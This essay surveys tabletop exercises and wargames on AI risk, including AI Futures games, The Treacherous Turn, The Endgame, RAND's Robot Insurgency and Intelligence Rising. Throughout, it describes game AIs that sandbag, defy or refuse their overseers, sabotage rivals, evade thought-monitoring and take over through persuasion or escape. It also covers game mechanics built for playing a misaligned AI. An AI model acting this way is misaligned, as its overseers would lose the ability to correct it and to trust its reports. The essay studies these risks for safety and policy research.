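People who discussed the game afterwards disagreed about whether real AIs would behave this way. An AI may expect that if it holds back, a rival company's AI will go ahead anyway, which is the argument human developers use. Training could also favour AIs that believe whatever makes them productive, and for an AI doing research, one such belief would be that its methods for controlling a successor probably work. On the other hand, humans rush partly because they are unsure whether the danger is real, and smarter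 AIs might resolve that doubt. They might also coordinate on stopping more easily than people do.

Another objection was that the refusal makes sense only if controlling a superintelligence is close to impossible. If the problem is only a little too hard for humans, a slightly smarter AI might solve it and carry on. The reply was that an AI that stopped to solve the problem, when its company had told it to work on raw capability, would already be showing that caution. This seems right, but it should not reassure humans much, because a misaligned AI would be working out how to make its successor loyal to itself.

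Schelling valued games for this kind of result. The scenario gave the AIs the job of improving themselves, and the players noticed that an AI with goals of its own might have good reason not to improve itself. People can now debate the idea on its merits, and it doesn't matter much whether the game was realistic.

An aligned AI can also hold back, which can make it look dangerous. In another game, the AI on the Western side was aligned, but the other players did not know it. Whenever the Western governments tried to find out what it could do, the AI player announced that it was sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability. The other Western players were horrified and assumed it was misaligned. The AI player explained only after the game that the purpose had been to ensure a smooth transition.

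Something similar happened in a game where the Trump administration had taken over the leading American company. The AI refused to do any more work on improving AI until people it trusted were in charge, but it was willing to sabotage China's progress because the race was still on. In what may have been the same game, the AI accepted the company's written rules, which included human flourishing, but doubted that the company's new leaders accepted them.

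From the outside, these AIs would be hard to tell apart from misaligned ones. They withheld their abilities, defied the people in charge and, in one case, made demands about who should hold power. A real lab that saw this behavior would have strong reasons to shut the system down, and might well be right to, because unlike the players it could not find out afterwards whether the AI was aligned. The exercise conveys this problem well because the human players don't know during the game what alignment the AI player has rolled.

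### Trust and persuasion

In several of these games the humans gave up control without resisting. At The Curve, Mowshowitz was struck most by how strongly events pushed the players to trust the AIs and accept that everyone was doomed if the AIs were misaligned. The AIs only had to appear helpful and aligned, without manipulating anyone, because any company or government that refused their help would lose to one that accepted it. Avoiding this would have required everyone to refuse together. Kwa drew much the same conclusion from Optimal China, where anyone who mattered strategically eventually needed an AI adviser.

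Delegating decisions to the AI makes sense if its advice is much better than human advice and rivals are using it. Both conditions are built into the scenario, and players can hand over decisions without having to face voters, lawyers or resentful staff. The games therefore show that well-informed people will delegate under those conditions, but not how quickly real institutions would.

Once AIs were advising everyone, Kwa found that the AIs used any conflict between humans to advance their own goals. The exercise gives the United States and China opposing interests and separates a company's leaders from its safety team, and the players added power struggles of their own. An AI player can gain influence by choosing which side to help. Real governments and companies have such conflicts too, but they probably arise more often when a dozen people with competing goals play out a crisis in one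 afternoon.

Kwa also thought that AIs could take over by persuasion surprisingly early, when they were very good at it but not yet superhuman. For example, an AI with slightly wrong values might obey its developer's written rules and let people correct it, while still being allowed to give advice. If its advice gradually convinced the people who write the rules that its own values were better, they would rewrite the rules to match, and the rules would no longer keep the AI safe. Kwa therefore suggested that developers lean towards AIs that defer more to human control, and in particular ones that avoid undue influence over their users.

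All of this depends on how persuasive AIs become, and when. Kwa was not sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in the exercise. Mowshowitz had no doubt that they eventually would be, but agreed that the timing of superhuman persuasion had a big effect on the game. The later it arrives, the more time people have to use capable AIs for safety research while they can still trust their own judgement.

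Some people at the same conference who expected very powerful AI still thought that humans were already close to the limit of persuasion. Mowshowitz considered this absurd. He argued, by his own account without persuading anyone, that an AI could start by imitating the best human persuaders and then improve on them by taking unlimited time to think, closely reading every signal the listener gives, rehearsing against simulated listeners, and never losing its temper.

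Sceptics argue that extreme persuasion may depend more on the audience than on the speaker. The most successful cult leaders attracted people who were open to joining a cult, and it is not obvious that any amount of skill would win over everyone else. The usual reply is that a few political and religious leaders won over whole countries, starting with very little, so persuasion can go further than the best cult leaders have taken it. But those leaders were also helped by unusual circumstances, and it is hard to say how much of their success a cleverer speaker could reproduce at will. A tabletop exercise cannot settle the question, because the person playing the AI has only human powers of persuasion, and the umpire or the president's player has to decide whether the AI would persuade the president.

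### How many AIs one player can stand for

A critic of Kwa's second game objected that it had too few AIs. Companies give their models standing instructions, called a system prompt, and customers add their own. The critic expects most of an AI's goals to come from such instructions, as they do today, and the values developers train into the model to act mainly as limits. Two copies of the same model with different instructions would then be equally intelligent AIs with different goals. The real world would contain thousands or millions of such AIs, and a game with one to four factions leaves out nearly all of that variety.

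The organisers replied that the number of AIs matters less than how much computing power each group controls. The copies running in OpenAI's own data centres had essentially the same instructions, with perhaps a few variants meant to work smoothly together. These copies made up 20% of all AIs at the start of the game and slightly more than half at one point. The five largest factions held about 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. The organisers therefore think it reasonable to model a few large factions and a crowd of minor AIs that can cause trouble and raise warnings but have little power.

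The organisers had also tried to represent the public's AIs. For part of the game, the public could not use the most advanced model, and a single AI with almost half of the world's computing power was far ahead of the rest. In another part, the public could use the best models. The public's AIs did not change the outcome much, though the organisers thought these AIs could have done so if there had been a pause. The organisers admitted that nobody can write down millions of goals, and invited the critic to come and play or to design a more decentralised version.

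The organisers have the stronger argument about power, provided that the shares of computing power are realistic and that copies with the same instructions do act together. The shares were part of their scenario, so the game is not independent evidence that they are realistic. The game also partly supported the critic's view that instructions matter. The AI ranked principles such as human rights first and obedience to the system prompt second, following OpenAI's published rules for its models. When a power struggle broke out inside an American lab, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write the prompt. AIs with different system prompts also frequently came into conflict.

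One person played all the AIs. If the AI factions disagree, that player has to imagine both sides of the argument, a task that Green and Armstrong's solitary forecasters did badly. More variety among the AIs would make this problem worse unless the organisers also found more people to play them.

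## The Treacherous Turn and The Endgame: a group as the AI

When one person plays the AI, that person has to come up with all of its plans. Two other games give the part to a group. In The Treacherous Turn, a tabletop role-playing game from 2023, all the players together play one misaligned AI and the umpire plays humanity. In The Endgame, which D. Scott Phoenix tested in Berkeley in 2026, three people played the AI in a room of about 40.

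### Humanity as the opponent

A treacherous turn is the moment when an AI that cooperated while weak stops cooperating because it is strong enough to win. Some time before AI 2027, Kokotajlo proposed a game about such an AI in *Two AI-risk-related game design ideas*. It would work like Dungeons & Dragons, and a group of friends would spend an evening together playing an AI that secretly wants to take over the world. The idea became a project at AI Safety Camp, a programme where teams do AI safety research. Kokotajlo mentored the project, and a small independent team finished the game.

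Kokotajlo (2023), in *The Treacherous Turn is finished!*, recommended the game as a way to red-team AI safety by thinking through safety plans from the AI's side. People can write scenarios for other groups to play, based on their own views about how advanced AI will arrive, how companies will try to keep it safe and what the law will require. In the original, more ambitious proposal, Kokotajlo hoped that the game would end the belief that people can always pull the plug, and that players would discover dangers nobody had thought of.

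Kokotajlo also hoped to learn how real scientists, chief executives and politicians would behave in a crisis by watching researchers and policy specialists play. This seems less likely to work, because someone playing the AI reveals what they think an AI would do, which may have little to do with how they would act as an official facing one.

One early commenter on the announcement mildly disliked that it put usefulness ahead of fun. A reply explained that the team had designed the game almost entirely to be fun, because it could not be useful otherwise, and that realism made it more enjoyable. Fun and usefulness still conflict in places. According to The Treacherous Turn's *Downloads*, the introductory scenario favours players who take risks and try outlandish things, and it makes progress easy. This suits beginners, but an umpire who runs the game this way will let some plans succeed that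 should fail, so a group's success is poor evidence of how a real AI would fare.

The umpire is a bigger limitation. In the AI Futures exercise, one AI player faces about a dozen people who each look after a different human interest. In The Treacherous Turn, one umpire has to think for every engineer, official and journalist the AI meets, and decide whether the AI has outwitted them. Schelling's remark about the things that would never occur to a person applies to the human side here, because nobody in the game will take a precaution that the umpire doesn't think of.

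### Goals, computing power and growing ability

The introductory scenario, *A Game Called Reality*, fixes the AI's goal in advance. The AI is a game-playing system whose score depends on expressions of human happiness. In the version that *AI takeover tabletop RPG the treacherous turn* offered to playtesters, it works in a nursing home and treats the outside world as a part of the game it has not yet reached. The players soon have to deal with the gap between expressions of happiness, which the developers measured, and happiness itself, which they presumably wanted. Everyone at the table knows the AI's goal, unlike in the AI Futures exercise.

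The AI's abilities are divided into fields called theories. The AI in the introductory scenario specialises in physical, agentic and epistemic theory, which roughly concern objects, agents and knowledge. It has no digital theory, although many of its obstacles are digital. An AI in this game can therefore be very good at some things and helpless at others, which is more realistic than a single score for intelligence. Scenarios are also divided into stages, and the introductory one opens in Confinement.

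In the game, the AI uses computing power on work that takes time. Players use a web tool to record the AI's upgrades and follow its longer computations, and the umpire uses it to track the date, background events and dice rolls. The record carries over between sessions.

None of this makes the players any cleverer. Kokotajlo's proposal had several suggestions for giving ordinary people some of the advantages, and some of the constraints, of an AI:

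- To represent fast thinking, the players can pause the game at any time, talk for as long as they like and question the umpire about the world. A speed score determines how much the AI can get done in an instant of game time.
- To represent better judgement, the players get tokens that undo whatever they have just done. The AI earns another token each time it improves itself.
- To represent copies that cannot communicate, the umpire takes some of the players into another room.
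- To represent overseers who can read the AI's thoughts, the umpire keeps a growing list of words that raise the alarm if any player says them.
- To represent partly successful safety training, the AI's values rule out certain acts, such as directly killing anyone.

The undo token, the cleverest of these, lets players use hindsight to imitate foresight, which people mostly lack. Suppose the players lie to an engineer, who checks the claim and calls security. They spend a token, and the conversation never happened, but they now know that this engineer checks things. In the story, the AI foresaw the problem and kept quiet. But the umpire invented the engineer's reaction, so the players have learned how the umpire thinks. A token also can't supply a good plan if nobody in the group has one.

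Kokotajlo also suggested that some ways of raising the AI's scores should risk creating a new AI that does not share the players' goals. The players would then face the problem that led the AIs in one AI Futures game to stop improving themselves.

The same proposal contained another game, "Summon Greater Player", a version of the strategy game StarCraft that would represent superior ability by bringing in a better player. Two to six players of similar skill start the match, and any of them can build a supercomputer, which summons a stranger from a higher skill level. The newcomer controls only that supercomputer and is out of the game after losing it. An aligned newcomer wins if the summoner wins, while a misaligned one wins only if everyone else loses, and only the newcomer knows which it is. Building research centres beforehand lowers the chance of misalignment.

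A summoner who wants help has to hand over some troops, and might station tanks around the supercomputer as a precaution. But the resources that make the newcomer useful also make rebellion easier. Whether the newcomer escapes depends on how the game is played, so no umpire has to decide if it is clever enough. The drawback is that everything happens within StarCraft, where skill means commanding troops well and there are no governments or laboratories to persuade. Kokotajlo also pointed out that the rules make rivalry look too sensible. In reality, a win by almost any group of humans would be much better for the others than a win by a misaligned AI.

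### Three people called "The AI"

The Endgame put the AI back among human opponents. Its teams included OpenAI, Anthropic, the American and Chinese governments, investors and the public. They took actions and made deals over three rounds, and the umpire decided the results. Phoenix was preparing the game for a conference attended by AI executives, so it had to be quick to teach. A game designer who joined the test wrote the main critique, *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*. A megagame is a game for dozens of players in teams.

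The United States and China went to war early. The three people playing the public complained for two rounds and then launched something like a coup against the American government, which the game never resolved. Phoenix had already dropped the European Union because the people playing it found little to do. The critic blamed some of these problems on treating every team alike. The public and OpenAI each had three players, the same kinds of action and the same amount of time to act.

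The AI team seems to have suffered most from this, since testers were unsure whether it was an AI or a group of criminals. The critic proposed giving the human hackers to the public and keeping the AI team for an AI acting on its own. But the testers' confusion was reasonable. A revised game might begin in early 2027, and the critic doubted that an autonomous superintelligence would already be running by then. If a team called "The AI" is active from the first round of such a game, it is fairly natural for players to guess that it represents criminals with a stolen model.

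The critic called the AI the hardest part of the game to model. Governments and companies exist when play begins, and their powers change slowly. The AI appears because other teams decide to build it, and each improvement can make it more dangerous. The game is dull and teaches little about the real danger if the AI starts out as capable as humanity, but if it starts out far more capable, the other teams have nothing to do.

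One proposed solution is to bring the AI in late. Its players would begin as spectators while the companies competed to build better models, and would gain more powers as the models improved. Each new model would earn its company money but might also be dangerous, so the companies would have to weigh profit against risk, and the AI's arrival would result from their choices. But the AI players would have to wait, possibly for one round of three, and Phoenix had removed the Europeans for having too little to do.

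The critic would also keep the AI's real abilities secret, since people fear a misaligned superintelligence partly because it could surprise them. The human teams would have to judge the AI's strength from what they saw it do, as a real company might. But secrecy makes the umpire harder to challenge. When a shutdown fails, the players can't tell whether the AI was strong enough to prevent it or the umpire just thought it should fail.

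The AI's growth would snowball until, at some level, the AI became almost unstoppable unless the whole world dropped everything to fight it. Because the rules would build in this growth, a human defeat would not be evidence that real AIs grow this way.

The critic was also considering giving each team a specific victory condition, probably public. If the AI met its condition, everyone else would lose. This would give rivals a reason to cooperate, but it would also reveal the AI's goal. That would remove the uncertainty that makes the goal draw interesting, and any chance that the AI was on their side.

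### What a group adds

A group will usually think of more plans than one person would, since each member overlooks different things. The members can also divide the work. In a three-person AI team, one can negotiate with a government while another approaches investors and the third watches the companies. Adler, playing the AI alone, could hold only one conversation at a time. Green saw no apparent gain in accuracy when forecasters worked together, but they were choosing an outcome from a list, which is a different task from inventing a plan.

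A group can be slower than a single player, because three people take longer to agree than one person takes to decide. In The Endgame, the AI team had to talk while everyone else was talking. Kokotajlo's pause rule solves this, since the AI team can then argue for ten minutes without using any game time. The playtests of The Treacherous Turn had a similar effect by accident, because follow-up sessions took place a week later and returning players had that week to think about the AI's next move.

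Arguments among the players can also change what the AI appears to want. With the AI whose score depends on expressions of human happiness, one player may think that any smile counts, another may want the residents to be truly happy, and a third may be bored and want some chaos. They may settle on a plan that no AI with just one of those goals would choose. This matters less if the players represent several AIs, and Kokotajlo suggested that they might be a society of AIs on one server. If they represent a single AI with one settled goal, the bargaining distorts the portrayal, and using a lone player avoids this.

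On the other hand, a group has to reason aloud. Anyone watching can hear which plans the AI considered and why it dropped them, whereas a lone player may have forgotten the reasons by the debrief or may give a neater version of them. The rule about forbidden words works only if players plan aloud.

A reader of the critique suggested going much further and letting an online audience play the AI through a chat channel. A crowd could work on many problems at once and notice far more than the people in the room, so the AI would seem much smarter than its opponents. This is probably the easiest way to give an AI player an obvious advantage. But a crowd needs a way to turn hundreds of suggestions into one decision, and a vote may favour the most entertaining plan over the best one. Secrets would also be hard to keep, since any viewer could warn the humans. It is a separate question whether any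 number of people amounts to a superhuman mind.

### Hurried rulings

The umpire has to rule on every extra idea from the AI's players. One person who had played both The Endgame and the AI Futures exercise complained that, in both, the results depended on improvised decisions by an umpire who was short of time. The player had wanted to trust that creative strategies would get an accurate response.

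The Endgame lasted about an hour and a half, so each round had at most half an hour. If 40 players form thirteen teams and the umpire spends half of each round on rulings, each team gets little more than a minute, in which the umpire may have to decide whether a cyberattack works or a government falls. The same player's AI Futures session took more than six hours, and the complaint still applied. The player thought the short game had taught about as much as the long one, so the extra hours may have added less than the organisers would hope.

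Firmer rules would reduce the load. The Endgame had no system of resources, so a company could simply announce a new model and China could simply announce a cyberattack. The critic proposed limiting the teams through five resources:

| Resource | What it would do in the game |
|---|---|
| Chip fabrication | Sets a bottleneck for everyone; slow to acquire and devastating to lose |
| Infrastructure | Keeps chip factories and computing power running |
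| Computing power | Runs existing models and, in much larger amounts, trains new ones |
| Talent | Trains models, at least early in the game |
| Capital | Buys the other resources and stakes in other teams |

With such a system, players can work out by counting whether a company can afford to train a model, so the umpire no longer has to decide. The critic also liked an idea from another megagame, *Watch the Skies*, in which one player interviews the others and writes the news, so that the umpires don't have to keep everyone informed. But somebody still has to improvise when players try something the rules don't cover.

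A language model could do some of the improvising. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre tried models in several wargaming jobs, including ruling on moves. Its *From Strategy to Code* reports that a game the AI ran alone had a coherent story but serious procedural failures. When the AI worked with people, it was good at teaching the game but less good at carrying out actions accurately. A coherent story could make these errors harder to notice, particularly for players who don't know the rules well.

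Matlin (2026) warns in *Position* that a model's rulings can be opaque and can themselves escalate a conflict. If models also play the sides, their output determines both what each side attempts and what happens as a result. Matlin therefore argues that no wargame using language models should inform policy without an auditable safety case, a documented argument, which others can check, that the game is safe for that purpose. An evening's game for 40 curious people doesn't need to meet that standard. A model that only explained the rules to newcomers would leave the umpire more time for rulings.

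## RAND's Robot Insurgency: a rogue AI that nobody plays

An umpire has much less to rule on when nobody plays the AI. In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, AI agents attack the United States and begin taking over factories, but they appear only in briefings RAND wrote beforehand. The participants play the officials who have to respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the scenario that RAND held over two months starting in the spring of 2025.

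The scenario is one of nine about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Rich Girven, writing in the newsletter of the RAND centre responsible for them, counted 52 sessions across the nine in about a year and described the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". The centre's web page, RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, now puts the number of sessions in the hundreds.

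### The "Day After" format

RAND first used the format in the early 1990s, in a study of nuclear proliferation for the US Air Force. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes groups of six to twelve people who acted as advisers to the President and wrote a memo at each of three steps. The first step was set on the day of a critical change, such as the loss of central control over the Soviet arsenal. In the second, they responded to the use of a nuclear weapon. In the third, they went back to months or years before the crisis and asked what the United States could have done to prevent it or limit the damage.

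The researchers considered having a second group play the new nuclear power, but decided against it. Each game might have developed differently, which would have made it hard to compare the groups' proposals, and running the games would have left the staff little time to watch. The researchers were mainly trying to survey opinion among the people in Washington who shape defence policy, and an opponent would have distracted from that. In all, 239 of these people took part in at least one exercise.

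*Pre-mortems and the Day After Game* (2009), a post on a wargaming blog, points out that the format has no strategic interaction, because everyone responds to the scenario as one group. It is therefore a tabletop exercise and not a wargame, although RAND often calls it a game.

### Two turns and an unknown attacker

A session of the AGI version takes two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to sixteen people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US President on security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and leads the discussion. Participants represent the interests of their assigned office but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it.

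The first turn takes place in late 2025 or early 2026. A cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the country, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Reports of similar attacks are coming in from around the world. An expert briefs the committee and answers questions, but the government does not know who is responsible.

In the second turn, a week later, the committee learns that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and are damaging economies and armed forces. They do not communicate, and their goals are unknown. The committee advises the President again and then reconsiders its earlier advice. In two of the runs, participants also discussed what the government could have done beforehand.

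Fifty people took part, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group consisted entirely of officials, including three current or former principals, while another had twelve members, of whom nine were junior analysts and only one was an official.

### What the participants wanted

Participants favoured different responses depending on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before it spread further. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time. A committee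 that blamed China in the first turn would have antagonised it for a week before finding out that it needed China's help.

Participants therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But they also worried that more attacks might follow, and this uncertainty made them more willing to act aggressively and accept disruption.

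Smith and colleagues identify three main requests from the discussions. Participants wanted the government to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly, probably with help from AI companies, where most of the experts work. They wanted infrastructure that could survive such an attack, with secure communications and backup systems. They also wanted a plan, written before the crisis, for finding and shutting down compromised machines.

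All four groups wanted to shut machines down but questioned whether the government could do it on a large scale. They did not know which infrastructure to unplug first, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors. Some participants suggested building physical off switches into robots and other connected machines, although the idea raised concerns about security and civil rights. Two groups discussed the public's role but could not agree on it. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

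Some of these results follow directly from the set-up. In the first turn, participants were not told who the attacker was, and they asked for a better way to identify attackers. In the second, the agents had spread almost everywhere, and many participants concluded that an effective response might be nearly impossible. The conflict between the possible responses is more informative, because the script did not specify how to treat China.

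RAND had also heard much of this from participants in an earlier exercise. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes a Day After exercise about cyberattacks during a conflict with Iran, which RAND ran six times in 1995. Those participants also found that the government might not know who was attacking, or even whether a failure was an attack or an accident. They liked the idea of a minimum set of information systems that would keep the country running, which is close to the backups that the 2025 groups requested. Most of the 2025 requests would therefore be useful against any large cyberattack. This makes the spending easier for officials to justify, but it also means that the exercise revealed less about rogue AIs in particular.

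The 1995 participants broadly agreed that shutting down an infrastructure would not be an effective defence, but the 2025 groups kept returning to the idea, perhaps because their attacker was an AI running on the machines.

### RAND's own limits

Smith and colleagues call their findings an "initial view" and say their list of capabilities is not exhaustive. They will not judge which policies are best until RAND has run a scenario many more times. In future runs, they may test whether it helps to give participants a way to identify the attacker or a finished response plan to criticise.

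RAND's method also leaves room for interpretation. Analysts who had watched the sessions chose the key issues from the notes and included capabilities that the discussion only implied. They pooled the results, so readers cannot tell what the group of officials recommended or whether the junior analysts would have agreed.

Readers can easily overlook such caveats. The blog that carries *Pre-mortems and the Day After Game* also recounts a 1964 dispute in which the critic Robert Levine warned that people would probably read a game's result as a confirmed policy conclusion if its wording allowed them to. Levine also thought that acting out a plausible event could make it seem probable. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) makes a similar complaint about AI companies, which now rehearse the aftermath of a catastrophic cyberattack. Lawson argues that news coverage treats the scenario itself as evidence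 of the threat, on the grounds that such serious people are worried.

### What a script gains

The script's main benefit here is that RAND can compare the four groups' discussions, because every group received nearly the same news, with small changes between runs. All four discussed who was responsible, two discussed the public, and in one somebody pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone network.

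A script also means that nobody has to play the AI. RAND's writers still had to guess how a rogue AI would behave when they decided that the agents would spread quickly, seize factories and stay silent. But they made those guesses in advance, with time to consult specialists. Other researchers can also read the scenario and object to it, whereas a player's improvised decisions are much harder to review.

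Because nobody plays the AI, participants can draw on experience they have instead of imagining what a rogue AI would do. A former deputy secretary, for example, knows how a department behaves in an emergency. Such people are also more likely to give up two hours than a whole day. The staff don't have to run an opponent, so they can concentrate on taking notes, as Millot and colleagues intended.

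The first turn also showed RAND's designers how the attack looked to people who didn't know an AI was behind it, which the designers couldn't judge for themselves because they already knew. Schelling made a similar point in the 1964 dispute, when he compared some uses of games to showing somebody else a picture with a face hidden in it. The person who drew the face can't judge how hard it is to find, because he can't stop seeing it. The test was imperfect, since people at an exercise about AGI will presumably suspect an AI sooner than a real committee would.

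### What it loses

Robot Insurgency has only one group making decisions, while Schelling's main definition of a game required at least two separate groups, neither of which knew everything the other was planning. He thought two such groups could produce bargaining, intimidation and misunderstanding in a way that no single team could.

RAND wrote the second briefing in advance, so every group learns a week later that the agents have spread worldwide, whether it isolates suspect data centres at once or prepares for war with China. All four groups wanted to counterattack in the second turn, and their ideas ranged from cutting off an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. An AI player might have answered that the agents had already copied themselves elsewhere. Without one, the exercise can show which weapons officials would ask for but can't test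 whether those weapons would work.

A scripted AI also cannot deceive anyone beyond what its writers planned. The participants' uncertainty about China gave a hostile AI an obvious opportunity, but nobody was playing the AI in this exercise. A player who heard the committee leaning towards blaming China could have planted evidence to encourage it, and the United States might have spent the week preparing to fight the wrong enemy. The participant who worried about the telephone network had noticed a similar danger, because an AI that controlled communications could listen to the committee's plans or forge its orders.

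A live opponent can also explain its decisions after the game. *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander*, published by CIMSEC, a maritime security organisation, says a red cell commander's job is to keep the other side alert and help it understand what the adversary is thinking. Participants in Robot Insurgency can ask the expert what happened, but because nobody plays the AI, they can't ask its player why it took the factories.

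The script also starts late. 26 people are already dead when the committee first meets, so the participants never have to decide whether to trust an AI that seems helpful, which was the hardest question in several of the AI Futures Project's games. In a 1973 RAND paper on scenario design, Peter deLeon distinguished between letting teams build up a crisis themselves and placing them in one where they have to act. He thought the second approach suited less experienced participants, such as students, because professionals know enough to drive events on their own. RAND used the second approach even though its participants sometimes included former deputy secretaries, but the two-hour length may have left it little choice.

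### An attacker without motives

RAND left its agents' motives unknown. This was defensible because a real government might know just as little after a week, and any particular goal would have invited argument about whether AIs are likely to have it.

Leaving out the agents' motives made some responses much harder to discuss. Governments usually deter an enemy by threatening something it values, or settle with it by offering something it wants. The participants did not know what the agents valued or wanted. They talked mostly about what the agents could do and how to stop them, and they wanted options for deterring other states that might take advantage of the crisis. They also asked for rules of engagement for a kind of opponent the country had never faced.

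In the second turn, the players had to make assumptions about the AI's goals and psychology before they could recommend anything, and they said they needed to understand both better in order to communicate with it. Smith and colleagues list this among the key issues, but the exercise could not resolve it. In a game with a goal draw, the AI has hidden goals, so its behaviour contains clues and the players can learn at the end whether they read them correctly. RAND's agents had no hidden goals, so a participant who thought they wanted resources was no more right or wrong than one who thought they were malfunctioning.

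The attacker's silence may also have made force look more attractive. When the other side makes no demands and answers no messages, nobody at the table has to argue for accepting an offer. A simple test would be to run the scenario again with one extra inject, in which the agents promise to leave the power grid alone if the government stops shutting down data centres. Some groups would probably split over it. Scripted messages couldn't sustain a negotiation for long, but they could show whether officials would consider one.

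A designer could also choose a goal in advance, keep it in a sealed envelope and write the injects to fit. If the goal were computing power, for example, the agents would take chip factories and leave car plants alone. Every group would still receive the same news, and the designer could check how many groups had worked out the goal.

### Misuse in the European exercises

European officials played an exercise in the same format in 2026, with a different kind of AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In each session, fifteen to twenty senior officials played members of a Cabinet.

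The AI in these exercises was FlowGPT, a fictional model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. It was not misaligned, and its developer had public funding and political support. Nobody seems to have played the model or the criminals, since the participants all played Cabinet officials. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards. Its weights were open, so anyone could download and run it, and the government lost the leverage it had over FlowGPT's developer.

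The discussions were therefore more about companies and politics. Acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong project, and nobody could assess the model without relying on the developer's possibly biased account of its risks. The officials also debated whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and concluded that governments should agree on the threshold beforehand. Shamir and colleagues do not list the AI's psychology among the main issues, and the officials had little reason to raise it, because the intentions that mattered were the criminals'.

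Using a script has a different drawback in this case because the criminals, unlike FlowGPT, had plans of their own for a player to pursue. They would presumably have moved to the open model as soon as the government restricted the first one. RAND Europe could have found people to play them fairly well, such as a detective who has spent years investigating ransomware gangs and knows how the gangs choose targets, what they charge and when they give up.

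## Intelligence Rising and model-run simulations: playing the AI company

Players can represent the executives who might build a dangerous AI as they would any other human role. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and technology companies racing to build powerful AI, and no team plays the AI. Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) conceived the game after joining a three-person role-play in Oxford in 2017. CSER's *Intelligence Rising* says that role-play "did not end well". Universities, think tanks, insurers and AI companies have since played the game.

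### Two actions and some dice

The standard game has four teams: the United States, China and a technology company from each country, such as Alphabet and Tencent. It takes four or five hours. Axios reports that the designers tried hard to make a much shorter version work but failed.

*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slides that introduce players to the rules, describes a turn that lasts about half an hour and usually represents two years. Each team chooses two actions, at least one of them public, and assigns its researchers to projects. A team can use military force, persuasion, hacking or money, and has a score for each. The teams negotiate first, then commit to their actions without knowing what the others have chosen.

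Research follows a technology tree, a chart on which each advance unlocks later ones. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes an early version in which a project gets one die for each unit of research talent. In the slides, a five or six counts as a success. If a project needs one success, three units of talent give it a 70% chance and six units give it 91%, so companies have a good reason to poach each other's researchers.

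A team wins if one of its scores stays three points above the next highest for a full turn, or if it safely develops transformative AI, which is at the end of the tree. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if anyone develops transformative AI with too little safety work.

### A misaligned AI as a bad roll

Teams must divide their talent between safety research and everything else. When a team builds transformative AI, the umpire judges how safe it is likely to be and usually rolls a die to decide whether it is. Each system gets its own roll, and one unsafe system is enough to ruin the ending, so a careful company can lose because of a careless rival. If each team has a 70% chance of building a safe system, the chance that all the systems are safe is 49% with two teams and 34% with three.

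After a bad roll, the umpire describes what the AI does. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* reports on a game in Paris with twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team cut off all chip exports to China within the first hour. On the turn when human-level AI came within reach, no team spent anything on safety. In the game's 2027, one team deployed a model without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, escaped through security flaws and killed everyone with nanotechnology.

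Nobody played that AI, so it had no goals for a player to discover, and it could not behave well during testing or flatter the chief executive who was deciding whether to release it. RAND at least decided in advance how its agents would behave, whereas here the umpire invents the AI's actions after the players have lost, so the nanotechnology is not evidence of anything. The decision to deploy is more interesting because the players made it themselves, knowing that the model might be unsafe.

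### What the facilitators saw in 43 games

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) collects lessons from 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, run between September 2020 and July 2024. It appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in the journal *Futures* the following year. Alexander Saeri, the only one of the four authors who had not run any of the games, led the review. Saeri gave each of the other three a summary of their own post-game reports. Each then listed answers to three questions: what policymakers need to know, which behaviour kept recurring, and how their own views had changed. Finally, the three grouped all the answers using virtual sticky notes.

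They agreed that the companies almost always raced when research was public. Company players spent a fair amount of time telling both governments how important safety was, while assigning most of their researchers to making AI more capable. As transformative AI came closer, they either ignored safety until the very end or tried to get governments to pay for it.

Deception was common in most games. In one example, Microsoft signs a treaty against advancing AI until all the safety research is complete, then keeps advancing it in secret. American companies hid their actions from their government much more often than Chinese companies did. The Chinese company's players tended to sit with the Chinese government's players and plan their turns together, although nobody had told them to.

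Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly. When one did, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity chose to cheat.

The most worrying result is that no team delayed deploying transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many of the players already knew about the risks, and in at least ten games more than half the players worked in AI development or governance. Players did sometimes pause earlier, before anyone had reached the end of the technology tree, and those games often avoided catastrophe. Restraint seems to have been easier when transformative AI was still some way off.

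An online game illustrates how this happens. The American team spent six years of game time negotiating a halt to most research on more capable AI, and every team signed. But companies that nobody was playing continued the research, and China was building a large lead in hacking. The American players therefore agreed to let Alphabet break the agreement by researching cyber weapons. Alphabet's player pursued general AI instead, reasoning that somebody was going to build it and that Alphabet had the most talent and had done the most safety work.

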